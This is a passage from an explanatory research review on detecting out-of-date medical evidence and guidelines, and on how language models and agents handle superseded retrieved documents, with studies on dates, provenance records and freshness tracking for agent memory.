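RAND's method relies more on experts. Reviewers list a review's conclusions, ask specialists whether each still holds, and compare the answers with a short literature search. A conclusion is "still valid" if the search finds nothing that conflicts with it and every expert who replies says it still holds. It is "possibly out of date" if some new evidence might change it or a minority of the experts think so, and "probably out of date" if the new evidence is substantial or most of the experts think so. Reviewers use "out of date" only when even a limited search can settle the question, such as when a drug has been withdrawn from the market.

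The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded a system that combines the two methods. For each review, one person searched five general medical journals and about five specialist ones, and the team added expert opinion and safety alerts from US, British and Canadian regulators. Ahmadzai and colleagues assessed 24 reviews this way and rated 2 as high priority for updating, 5 as medium and 17 as low.

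The time since a review's last search was only a rough guide to its priority. The two urgent reviews had gone 29 and 54 months without a new search, while a medium-priority review had gone 62 months and a low-priority one 33. *Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*, a conference abstract by Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, reports that only 35% of the experts replied in the first round and that only one of nine safety alerts affected a review's priority. When the team reassessed 10 reviews six months later, one had changed priority, so a yearly check would probably have been enough.

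Checking whether such verdicts are right requires updating even the reviews that supposedly don't need it, and publishers rarely pay for that. The US agency happened to commission full updates of nine reviews that RAND had assessed in 2009, including two that were low priority for updating. Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, matched 127 of the old conclusions with new ones. They rated the agreement good if the update confirmed the verdict, fair if it partly confirmed it, and poor if it contradicted it.

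| RAND's verdict in 2009 | Conclusions | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid | 85 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly out of date | 27 | 11 | 16 | 0 |
| Probably out of date | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of date | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Agreement was good for 83% of the conclusions and at least fair for 99%. However, the method was much more reliable when it classified a conclusion as still valid than when it flagged one. Of the 85 conclusions it classified as still valid, 83 held up fully, but only 22 of the 42 it flagged had changed substantially. For an agent, this is better than the reverse, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, while a false "still valid" can lead to a wrong action.

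Both kinds of error occurred in a review of acid reflux. The 2009 team wanted to delete a conclusion about endoscopic treatment because it believed the three procedures were no longer on sale, but one was still in use and another later came back. The team also accepted as valid the conclusion that drugs and surgery relieve symptoms about equally well. The update found that surgery did better, partly because of a study published after the team's search.

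These results come from only nine reviews, and the same centre made both sets of judgements without blinding. The priority given to each review as a whole matched in seven of the nine cases. Shekelle and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 for this agreement. Calculating kappa from their table gives 0.74 if near misses, such as "high" for "medium", count as half agreement, and 0.65 if they count as disagreement.

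Purely statistical methods look less promising. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* found that several of them gave inconsistent results about which reviews needed updating. They also don't account for new harms or better alternative treatments. Garner and colleagues concluded from experience with all these tools that "mechanical rules appear unworkable".

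### Living reviews that lapse

Living mode should end when one of the three entry conditions no longer holds, or when the team runs out of money or people. Cochrane recommends asking every year whether to continue. A team that stops should publish a final update and state in the abstract how long the review was living and why it no longer is. Under a reporting standard from November 2024, the *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, authors should state their plan for retiring the review or say that they have none.

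Authors have tended to stop updating living reviews without announcing it. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) surveyed 76 living reviews, most of them about COVID-19, found in a search up to April 2021. The median review had two versions, counting the original. Updates that did appear were close to schedule, with a median interval of 1.12 times the planned one. But of the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, 8 had gone more than three times that interval since their last version. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice.

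Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews show the same pattern over a longer period. De Silva and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 were still labelled as living in June 2023, although 7 of those 20 had gone over a year without a new version. For six reviews, the teams had promised updates every four to six months, but only one review kept to that schedule. Funding ran out, clinicians went back to their normal work, and editing slowed down. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 were published within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later were published that quickly.

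Many of these reviews may not have qualified as living. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues compared 23 Cochrane living reviews with 23 from elsewhere. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions for qualifying as living, and none of the others did. They then checked ten reviews published between January 2025 and January 9, 2026. Four of the five Cochrane reviews met the conditions, compared with one of the five others. This may be an improvement, but ten reviews are too few to tell. The results also depend on what the reviews reported, so some may have met a condition without being counted.

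A team with enough support can keep a living review going. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce et al., 2024) describes a Cochrane review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. A review whose authors left in 2021 can still be labelled "living", so an agent has to compare the date of the last search with the schedule the authors promised.

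### Automated updating

AI can now do much of the repetitive work that wears these teams out. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models search for studies, screen them, extract data, rate the certainty of the evidence and draft recommendations. At several steps, two models work in parallel, and the system calls in an expert when they disagree. Experts also approve the question at the start and make the final decision on each recommendation.

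Lin and colleagues tested GUIDE on 12 questions from four NICE eye-care guidelines. With expert help, it included 88.9% of the studies that NICE had included, matched 86.1% of NICE's certainty ratings, and agreed with 91.7% of its recommendations. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of expert work. Every step in this test started from NICE's own materials, so a search error could not affect later steps. A separate test ran the process from start to finish on six questions published after the model's training data ended, and GUIDE still performed well.

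Without the experts and the paired models, a single GPT-4.1 model found 79.8% of the studies instead of 88.9%, and its agreement with NICE on certainty fell from 86.1% to 68.8%. Part of this loss came from removing the second model, so it doesn't measure the experts' contribution alone. The gap may well be smaller now, because much stronger models have come out since GPT-4.1 was released in 2025.

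In the full GUIDE system, about 2% of data items were wrong, and every error was a missing number. GUIDE alerts an expert when its two extractions differ, but these omissions produced no difference. This weakness may persist with better models. An agent that compares two readings of a source has the same weakness, because the readings can agree even when both are incomplete.

Lin and colleagues also used GUIDE to help update a real guideline on choosing artificial lenses for cataract surgery. Raters found the result far more acceptable than the original, but the original was ten years old, so they would have preferred almost any competent update. A more informative comparison, with an update by humans alone, showed no significant difference in outcomes (P = 0.588), and the GUIDE version took substantially less time and expert effort. The lack of a significant difference is encouraging but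 does not prove that the two updates are equally good.

### What a knowledge store can copy

The bookkeeping of a living review also suits the documents and notes an agent relies on. A store can separately record when someone last checked each recommendation, not just each document, and when its text last changed. It can also list evidence awaiting a decision and keep old notices instead of overwriting them. In the invented hospital, a notice reading "new evidence of harm in patients over 75, revision under way" would have given the agent a reason to stop and ask during the five months between the new trial and the protocol's withdrawal.

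Software can also withdraw the label when the work stops, which review teams have failed to do. The survey protocol *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* counts a review as no longer living once three times its planned interval has passed without an update. A store could apply a similar rule to checks. If an item is due for a monthly check and has gone three months without one, the store would mark it "unchecked" without anyone having to remember to write a retirement notice. A shorter limit would suit items that could do serious harm.

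Some triggers, such as a new edition, a retraction or a drug's withdrawal, are recorded events that a program can watch for. Deciding whether a new trial should change a recommendation usually takes judgment about how similar the trial's patients are to one's own, how far to trust the trial, and how much harm is acceptable for the benefit. In the Spanish study of 113 recommendations, clinicians and a methodologist agreed little better than chance on which studies could trigger an update. An agent can find a relevant trial, attach it to the recommendation and suggest a possible change, such as a new dose, but people with clinical responsibility should make the decision.

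## What do language models do with a retrieved document that is out of date?

A notice such as "revision under way" protects a patient only if the model that reads it changes its answer. Experiments since 2025 have found that models generally rely heavily on a retrieved document, whether or not it is still accurate.

The invented hospital can illustrate three separate failures. The agent may mistake the withdrawn 20 mg protocol for the current one because it does not notice that the source is old. It may notice that the protocol is old and order 20 mg anyway. Or it may find the new protocol and apply only part of it, for instance by cutting the dose to 10 mg for every adult instead of only for patients over 75. Better dates on documents could help with the first failure but would do little for the third.

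### What models remember without a document

A model that ignored its documents would have to rely on its training data, which favours older knowledge. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned the abstracts of Cochrane reviews into 16,501 questions, each with the answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had published more than one version of the review for 1,535 of the questions, and the answer changed for 512 of those, or a third. Between 1998 and 2002, the conclusions of only 9% of updated reviews changed. But the newer figure covers up to nine versions of a review and includes changes from "not enough information" to a definite answer, which were the most common.

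Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory. They gave the outdated answer between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. A model guessing at random among the three answers would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so these rates are weak evidence that the models favor outdated answers. The trend over the full set of questions is stronger evidence. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although the models' training data ran to 2023. This may be because older reviews are mentioned more often in training data, since people have had longer to cite and discuss them. Their titles do appear more often in OLMo 2's training data, which is public.

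Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of older and newer guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the other two wrong answers 2.9%. If it had erred at random, it would have chosen those two answers twice as often as the outdated one. Most of its errors therefore look like recall of old guidance, although the outdated recommendation may simply be the most plausible wrong answer.

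Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with medical advice that experts had reversed. Twelve models each got at least 88% of questions right when the reversal was long settled, but their scores on recent reversals ranged from 61% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3). An agent therefore can't assume its memory is reliable up to its training cutoff.

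Models are also bad at recalling what used to be correct, which matters to anyone who audits an old decision. When Guan and colleagues asked models what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. The researchers also asked about the old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 placed the switch in the right year for under 4% of the guideline pairs, and for 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern.

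### An old passage next to the current one

Searches often return both current and outdated versions of a fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 96,124 questions. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. They then tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 70, 8 and 7 billion parameters. Every passage carried the date of its last change, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prioritise the newest information.

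A model earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for saying it was unsure, and −1 for a wrong answer, so its score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The table compares two sets of three passages. Both include the current passage, but one also includes an outdated passage where the other has one that is merely unhelpful.

| Model | Current passage and two unhelpful ones | Current passage, one outdated and one unhelpful | Change in score |
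|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% correct, 4.3% wrong | 81.1% correct, 14.1% wrong | −21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% correct, 4.9% wrong | 66.9% correct, 18.7% wrong | −36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% correct, 4.1% wrong | 54.5% correct, 19.9% wrong | −38.6 |

The model was given the right answer in every case. Ouyang and colleagues report that outdated passages lowered this score by 20% or more. For the largest model, the share of correct answers fell by 12 percentage points and the share of wrong ones rose by 10. Raising the number of unhelpful passages from two to six lowered that model's performance by less than one point, so the extra text was not the problem. An outdated passage does more damage, presumably because it offers a definite answer to the same question.

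These models did worse with an outdated passage than with no passage. When a search returned the outdated passage without the current one, they tended to give confident wrong answers. When it returned neither, they were more likely to say that they didn't know.

The order of the passages also made a large difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 79 with the newest passage first and 54 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 7 with the newest first and 52 with the oldest first. Sorting documents by date may therefore help one model and harm another.

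This test is limited because each outdated passage came from an earlier version of the same Wikipedia article as the current one, so the two passages were nearly identical. On the open web, old and new sources differ in style, length and origin, which could make conflicts between them easier or harder to spot.

### When a document overturns a right answer

A model that answers wrongly with an outdated document might have been wrong without it too. Ahmed and colleagues removed this ambiguity by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly from memory. Their measure is

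P = (answers right without the document and wrong with it) / (answers right without the document).

Researchers collected 317 cases in which an official source had reversed its position: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each case, they wrote a short statement of the old position, with its year, and gave it to the model along with the question.

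The wording around the document strongly affected how often models' right answers were overturned. The mildest prompt contained only a line such as "Retrieved documentation from [year]", followed by the old recommendation. On medical questions, this overturned 30% of the right answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction turned 19 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

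The 66% and 75% figures partly measure obedience to the developer, because the models had been told to follow the document. The 30% and 37% figures measure how far models defer to a document without being asked. The higher figures still matter in practice, since a company that wants its assistant to stick to company documents may well include such an instruction.

Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its right answers in medicine, more than the 8B version. It lost 35% in law, 41% in platform policy and 17% in software. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory. When given one outdated document, probably also with the instruction, it lost 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples outside medicine are small, but the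 gap between medicine and the other subjects is too wide to be chance. Its cause is unclear.

When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with the current one, no right answer became wrong, and the current document corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that models had got wrong from memory. A model that resisted all documents equally would lose these corrections, so models need to resist only the documents that no longer apply.

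### Dates and a stated end of validity

To test whether models can make that distinction, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old advice stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document, question and answer options twice, changing only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. The old advice was still valid on the first date but not on the second, so the model should choose the old answer the first time and the current answer the second time.

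They summarised the results as a gap,

G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it is superseded),

which is 1 for a model that always switches and 0 for one that takes no account of the date. In two further versions, they also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
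|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when the end of validity was stated.

The low figures for dates alone should not count entirely against the models. If a document is dated 2019 and the question 2026, a model cannot tell from those dates that the advice stopped being valid in 2024. It would need to have that information already. If the document states when the advice stopped being valid, the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows more about what a document needs to include than about models' judgement. Large models can use an end date very well, which is a good reason to store one, but the small models often failed even at the comparison.

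Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models for the components through which the date affects the answer. The components they found also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to decisions about whether a number exceeds a threshold. This fits the idea that the models check validity the same way they make other comparisons. The analysis covered at most 20 cases per model, all of which the model had handled correctly.

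### Filtering by date before the model reads

Search software could instead keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a simulated search engine that held old and new versions of every article. When the search engine ignored dates, the top five results included the current version for 87.1% of questions and an outdated version for 88.4%. Penalizing older documents cut the outdated figure to 49.5%, but it also cut the current figure to 70.2%.

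Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It takes the four best matches and scores each document as

0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about supersession.

Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. In medicine, GPT-4o's rate fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. However, more than half of the right answers were still overturned in each of these tests.

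Without dates, the gains shrank to between 1 and 4 points in three tests, and results in the fourth got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document. This is a serious weakness because publication dates can mislead, as in the dispute over the chronic fatigue review. Even a correct date does not show whether the newest document has taken effect.

### Recognising an old document and following it anyway

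Some results suggest that models can recognise a document as outdated and still use it. In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label medical documents "current", "superseded" or "uncertain". Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded. It had answered 53 of the questions about them correctly from memory, but got 35 of those 53 wrong when given the outdated document and told to follow it. Qwen2.5-7B labelled most outdated documents as uncertain. It had answered 49 of the questions about those documents correctly from memory, but got 36 of the 49 wrong when given the document and the same instruction.

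Three details of the experiment make this result less damning. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so the model could not see its own label when it answered. Llama-3.1-8B also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its label is weak evidence that it knew about the particular change. Finally, both models were instructed to follow the document. The experiment shows that asking a model about a source's status in one step does not protect the next step unless the system passes the result on to it.

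Ouyang and colleagues report a related finding for cases where the model had both a current and an outdated passage. Llama-3.1-70B answered wrongly 4.2% of the time when it judged both passages correctly, 72.7% when it misjudged both, and 35.9% when it recognised the outdated passage but not the current one. They read the last figure as evidence that recognising old information does not stop a model from using it. However, in those cases the model had in effect rejected both passages, and it rarely followed the outdated passage when it also recognised the current one.

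This suggests that a warning to an agent about an outdated document should point to the replacement. "Superseded by the protocol of March 2" tells the agent which document to use, while "possibly out of date" leaves it to choose between a doubtful document and its memory. None of these experiments compared the two wordings, so this is an inference.

### Applying part of an update

An agent that has found the right source can still fail to update its answer fully. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. Each model received the earlier recommendation, its year, and the relevant evidence from the newer guideline, and was asked for an updated recommendation. The models did not have to search or work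 out which source was newer.

GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision. These could be the dose, schedule, treatment threshold, patient group or strength of the advice. The table gives the results for 5 of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
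|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised a change 20 percentage points more often than it fully applied one. Larger models in the same family did better on most measures, but this gap hardly narrowed.

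Qwen3-4B failed to apply the full change in 41.5% of cases, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More often, it left out part of the new recommendation or got a detail wrong. It kept old content most often when a guideline had changed the strength of its advice (10.7%) and least often when the guideline had added something new (3.0%). When one recommendation completely replaced another, Qwen3-4B recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but fully applied it in only 41.1%, the lowest rate for any type of change. There were only 73 replacements, and the overall differences between types of change could be due to chance.

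Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize updated evidence over conflicting older guidance. Retained outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full application rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%. This makes sense if the main problem is omission, because telling a model which source to prefer does not tell it to include details such as an age limit.

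Some omissions may just reflect brevity, because the prompt asked for a concise answer and "fully applied" is a demanding standard. Models did worse when the new recommendation was long. GPT-5 graded the answers and also helped build the benchmark. To check its judgements, two physicians assessed 300 answers, including extra cases of some difficult types. They found an even larger gap between recognising the change (92.3% of answers) and applying it fully (52.0%). Of the 144 answers they considered incomplete, they judged 61 to be clinically incorrect.

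So more than half of the incomplete answers in that sample were still acceptable as advice. An agent that places orders can leave out less. A doctor who reads "reduce the dose in older patients" can look up the age and the dose, but an order needs both values, so an agent that has dropped one still has to supply it.

### Searching for newer guidance

An agent with web access can look for a newer source itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while treating patients. The study compared the US editions from December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 283 topics that the publisher had revised, about half (140) contained a substantive clinical change.

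They used those 140 topics to generate 630 patient cases in which the right plan depends on the updated guidance. Seven Gemini models, from the Flash and smaller Flash Lite series, wrote a plan for each case. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the plans on a four-point scale, and only plans with the top grade counted as adherent.

Without any document, 70.9% of the plans were adherent on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the revised edition directly raised it by 15.0. Every model did much worse with the superseded edition than with no document. Ouyang and Ahmed reported similar results for smaller and older models, but the outdated documents they used were single sentences or short passages instead of a full clinical reference page.

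On average, about 29 plans in 100 fell short without help. The right document would fix about 15 of these, but a web search fixed only 4 or 5, so the search failed to deliver most of the benefit of current guidance. The other 14 or so fell short even with the right document. The document's length probably explains some of these failures. On Google's main set of 3,200 cases, every model did better with a condensed excerpt than with the full page, which also covers patients and stages of disease that don't apply to the case.

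Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that a single search can miss recent revisions or return older pages that compete with the new one. Models may also not read what they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. Models often answered from the extracts on the results page without opening the source, which was associated with more outdated answers. In some cases the new evidence influenced a model's internal predictions, but the final answer still favoured the old information. Here the model relies on its old memory over a new document, which is the opposite of the error that Ahmed and colleagues measured.

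More elaborate search tools have given mixed results. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that search the medical literature. On questions about current guidance, one system raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.2, while GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point in either direction. The largest gain, 14.1 points, was for GPT-5 on questions about past guidelines. In one failure they examined, the system found the right guideline, but a general web search added documents that conflicted with it.

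Google's study also included sources that were valid but did not apply to the patient. BMJ Best Practice has separate US and international editions, and 731 pairs of cases depended on differences between them. Without a document, the models scored 11 points higher on the US cases than on the international ones. Giving them the edition for the wrong region sharply reduced adherence in both groups. Marking a document as current therefore isn't enough, because a model may follow a current document written for other patients.

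### Doctors with and without AI

In another arm of Google's study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 general cases, separate from the cases built around updated guidance. They could consult their usual references but not AI, and 50.5% of their plans were adherent. Adherence rose to 70.0% after they saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and had a chance to revise their plans. The revisions raised the grade of 25.5% of the plans and lowered the grade of 3.0%. The gain was largest in specialist cases, where adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%.

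Only 2.0% of the physicians' plans contained a major deviation, and most of the others left something out, so the low starting figure doesn't mean that half of the plans were dangerous. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, outside the physicians' normal work. The grading also rewards long lists of tests and referrals, which are easy for a model to write but take up patients' and hospitals' time and money. No group of physicians revised their plans without AI, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

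The physicians did reject some bad advice. In one case the AI recommended starting thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the physician left that out while accepting other suggestions. But none of the advice they saw came from a superseded guideline, so we can't tell from the study how often a doctor would catch such advice. This matters for any system that relies on a person's approval to guard against outdated sources.

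### From test answers to an agent's actions

All of these percentages come from tests that include an outdated document or a recent change, so they don't measure how often an agent will meet one. Suppose 5% of an agent's searches return only an outdated document, and such a document causes the model to get 30% of its otherwise correct answers wrong. Across all its searches, the agent would then lose 1.5% of its otherwise correct answers. The 5% is invented, and the real figure will vary widely between a well-kept hospital register and an old company wiki.

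The planted documents were also simpler than real ones. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, each document was a single sentence with a year. It had no reference list, link to a newer edition or banner marking the page as replaced, and the model could not look further. A capable agent might notice such clues and investigate. But a real guideline also gives reasons and cites trials, which could make its outdated advice more persuasive than a single sentence.

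Many of the models tested are small or old. The most detailed experiments on dates and labelling used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. Large models did clearly better than small ones in the date experiment, which suggests that newer models may do better still. But GPT-5.5's results in medicine and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol show that greater ability had not removed either problem by 2026.

Benchmarks can also go out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on current cancer guidelines and tested it on an older benchmark. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer, where the answer key was largely out of date. A developer choosing between the original and trained models by their lung cancer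 scores would have picked the one not trained on current guidelines.

All of these experiments graded answers, and none let a model place an order or change a file. An answer can mention the year of its source, which may prompt a reader to check it. An order for 20 mg doesn't show the pharmacy how old its source is, and the agent's later steps will treat the order as correct. An agent can also do things that most of these tests didn't allow, such as checking the hospital's register before it acts. To find out whether it would, researchers need to let agents choose which notes to verify, and count wrong actions as well as wrong answers.

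## What should an agent record about the source of what it knows?

An agent can verify a saved note only if it knows which text the note came from and where to find the current version. The note "adult dose 20 mg" by itself contains neither. A provenance record stores both next to the note. The table shows the record for the invented hospital's 20 mg rule as it should look on June 10, 2026, after the agent has checked the hospital's register of protocols.

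| Field | Entry for the 20 mg rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Painkiller protocol of January 2024: "20 mg a day for all adults" | Mixing up editions, or giving the adult dose to a child |
| Search date | February 2023, for the review behind the protocol | Underestimating the age of the evidence |
| Publication date | January 2024 | Mistaking a reissue for new evidence, when compared with the search date |
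| Validity interval | January 2024 to March 2, 2026 | Using a rule too early or too late, or judging an old decision by today's rule |
| Superseded by | Protocol of March 2, 2026 | Rejecting the old dose without finding the new one |
| Retraction status | No retraction found among the trials behind the rule, June 10, 2026 | Counting an unreliable trial as support |
| Last checked | June 10, 2026, in the hospital's register | Relying on an old answer to "is this current?" |
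| Derived from this rule | The note "adult dose 20 mg" and 14 renewal orders | Leaving copies in use after the rule changes |

The record covers one recommendation because the rest of the protocol may have a different history. If the agent had filled it in during February 2026, it would have entered "none known" for both the end date and the replacement. In June, only the "last checked" date would have shown that this answer was four months old. For the same reason, the agent should put a date beside "no retraction found".

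*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case with the same gap. In 2016, the American Society of Clinical Oncology published a guideline on using biomarkers to choose drug treatment for early breast cancer. A 2019 update incorporated results from a large new trial, TAILORx, and changed the threshold for chemotherapy for many patients. An agent with only the 2016 citation could fill in the source and publication date, and should enter "unknown" for the rest.

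### What a status line supplies

Publishers could fill in several fields themselves. El Mikati and colleagues developed *A framework for the development of living practice guidelines* (2022) with 51 people experienced in guidelines. Under this framework, the individual recommendation is the unit that a panel updates. Publishers should also report the date up to which they have monitored the evidence, according to Medical Xpress's (2022) account of the framework.

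Schünemann (2023), in *Living guidelines*, showed what this could look like. Under the recommendation and its certainty rating come four short items:

- "Evidence surveillance current to: November 7, 2021"
- whether the panel modified the recommendation when it last reconsidered it
- whether this version is the latest
- a link to the latest version, if there is a newer one

The first item gives the search date, and the last two give the replacement. The second helps show whether an unchanged text is still right or has been neglected, which Cochrane's publication record leaves unclear. "Unmodified" means that a panel reviewed the advice and kept it.

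A "latest version" line has no date, so a saved copy will still read "latest version" after the publisher has replaced the article. The reporting standard for living reviews, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, avoids this because it calls for the date of the last status update as well as the date of the last search. An agent should store both dates and record "latest" as "latest on June 10, 2026". It may have to look outside the article for the status, because the standard allows authors to post it on a separate web page if the journal won't publish it.

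### Why a correct link is not enough

A link to a source stays correct even after a newer version replaces the source. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that rejoin a team after the other members have changed the plans. For each saved item, the system checks separately whether it has a traceable source, whether it is still in force, whether it suits the task, and whether the agent may use it.

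In one test of TRACE, half the cases depended on old information that was still valid and half on information that had gone out of date. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the outdated information, depending on the model. Restoring all the agent's old notes and discarding them all each failed completely on one half of the cases. On another benchmark, where updates stated explicitly what they replaced, TRACE did no better overall than simpler methods. Recording what each update replaces therefore seems to remove much of the need for elaborate checking.

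Records that share a source can also make weak support look strong. Suppose the hospital's protocol, a pharmacy leaflet and the agent's own note all give a dose of 20 mg, and all three trace back to the same review. An agent that counts documents will count three sources, though there is only one. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes treating two records as independent only if they have no original source in common.

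He and Yu tested their full set of rules on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the agent should not have made the statement outright. A simpler rule that relied on source labels let through 18 of those 19. The full rules let through none and allowed all five statements that had proper support. No language model took part, so the test shows only that the rules work as designed.

### Separate grades for evidence and freshness

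A record is useful only if it changes what the agent does. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that gives every stored fact two grades. The evidence grade is "proven", "partial" or "unknown", depending on how well someone established the fact. The freshness grade is "fresh" or "stale", depending on whether the source has changed since then, so a fact can be both proven and stale.

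The system detects changes by storing a hash of the exact lines the agent checked and later comparing it with a hash of the current lines. A hash is a short code computed from text, and changing any character in the text almost certainly changes the code.

If an answer depends on several facts with evidence grades e₁ to eₙ, its own grade is the weakest of them:

grade = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

If any of those facts is stale, the system refuses to answer and lists what someone needs to recheck. Suppose an agent calculates how many tablets a patient needs for a month. The dose and tablet strength are proven, but a model has guessed from the patient's notes how many doses the patient skips, so the system labels the answer "partial". Once the hospital replaces the dosing protocol, the dose is stale and the system gives no answer. Refusing is stricter than attaching a warning, and the experiments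 in which models recognised an old document and followed it anyway are a good argument for it.

Hsu and colleagues allow a third outcome besides "affected" and "unaffected". If the source has changed and the new text is unavailable, a claim becomes "unprovable". The agent has to report this instead of guessing, but it may leave working code in place.

The test used seven generated software projects. Each had 96 behaviours that an earlier session had verified against a reference, and each then received a new reference with around 18 changed values and three missing ones. The agent had to work out which verified claims it could no longer support, using either hashed records, prose notes on what someone had checked and where, or no records. A score of 1 means it withdrew every claim it should have and no others.

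| Model | Hashed records | Prose notes | No records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

These are medians across the seven projects. For Haiku, the smaller model, hashed records did best in every project. Prose notes did no better than no records, although they were complete and correct. They gave the location of each check but not the content that the agent had checked against. Sonnet had little need of records because it could usually work out the old values from the project's own code. An agent can do this only where something other than its records preserves the old values.

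Only one session with hashed records scored poorly. In that session, the memory listed the right claims, but the agent found reasons to dismiss most of them. In another session, the agent identified all 17 affected behaviours but then broke the whole project while editing it. The test also did not cover the weakest-grade rule, because each claim depended directly on its source and there was no chain to grade.

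A system that tracked whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, when only about 17 were affected. This is another reason to track individual recommendations rather than whole guidelines.

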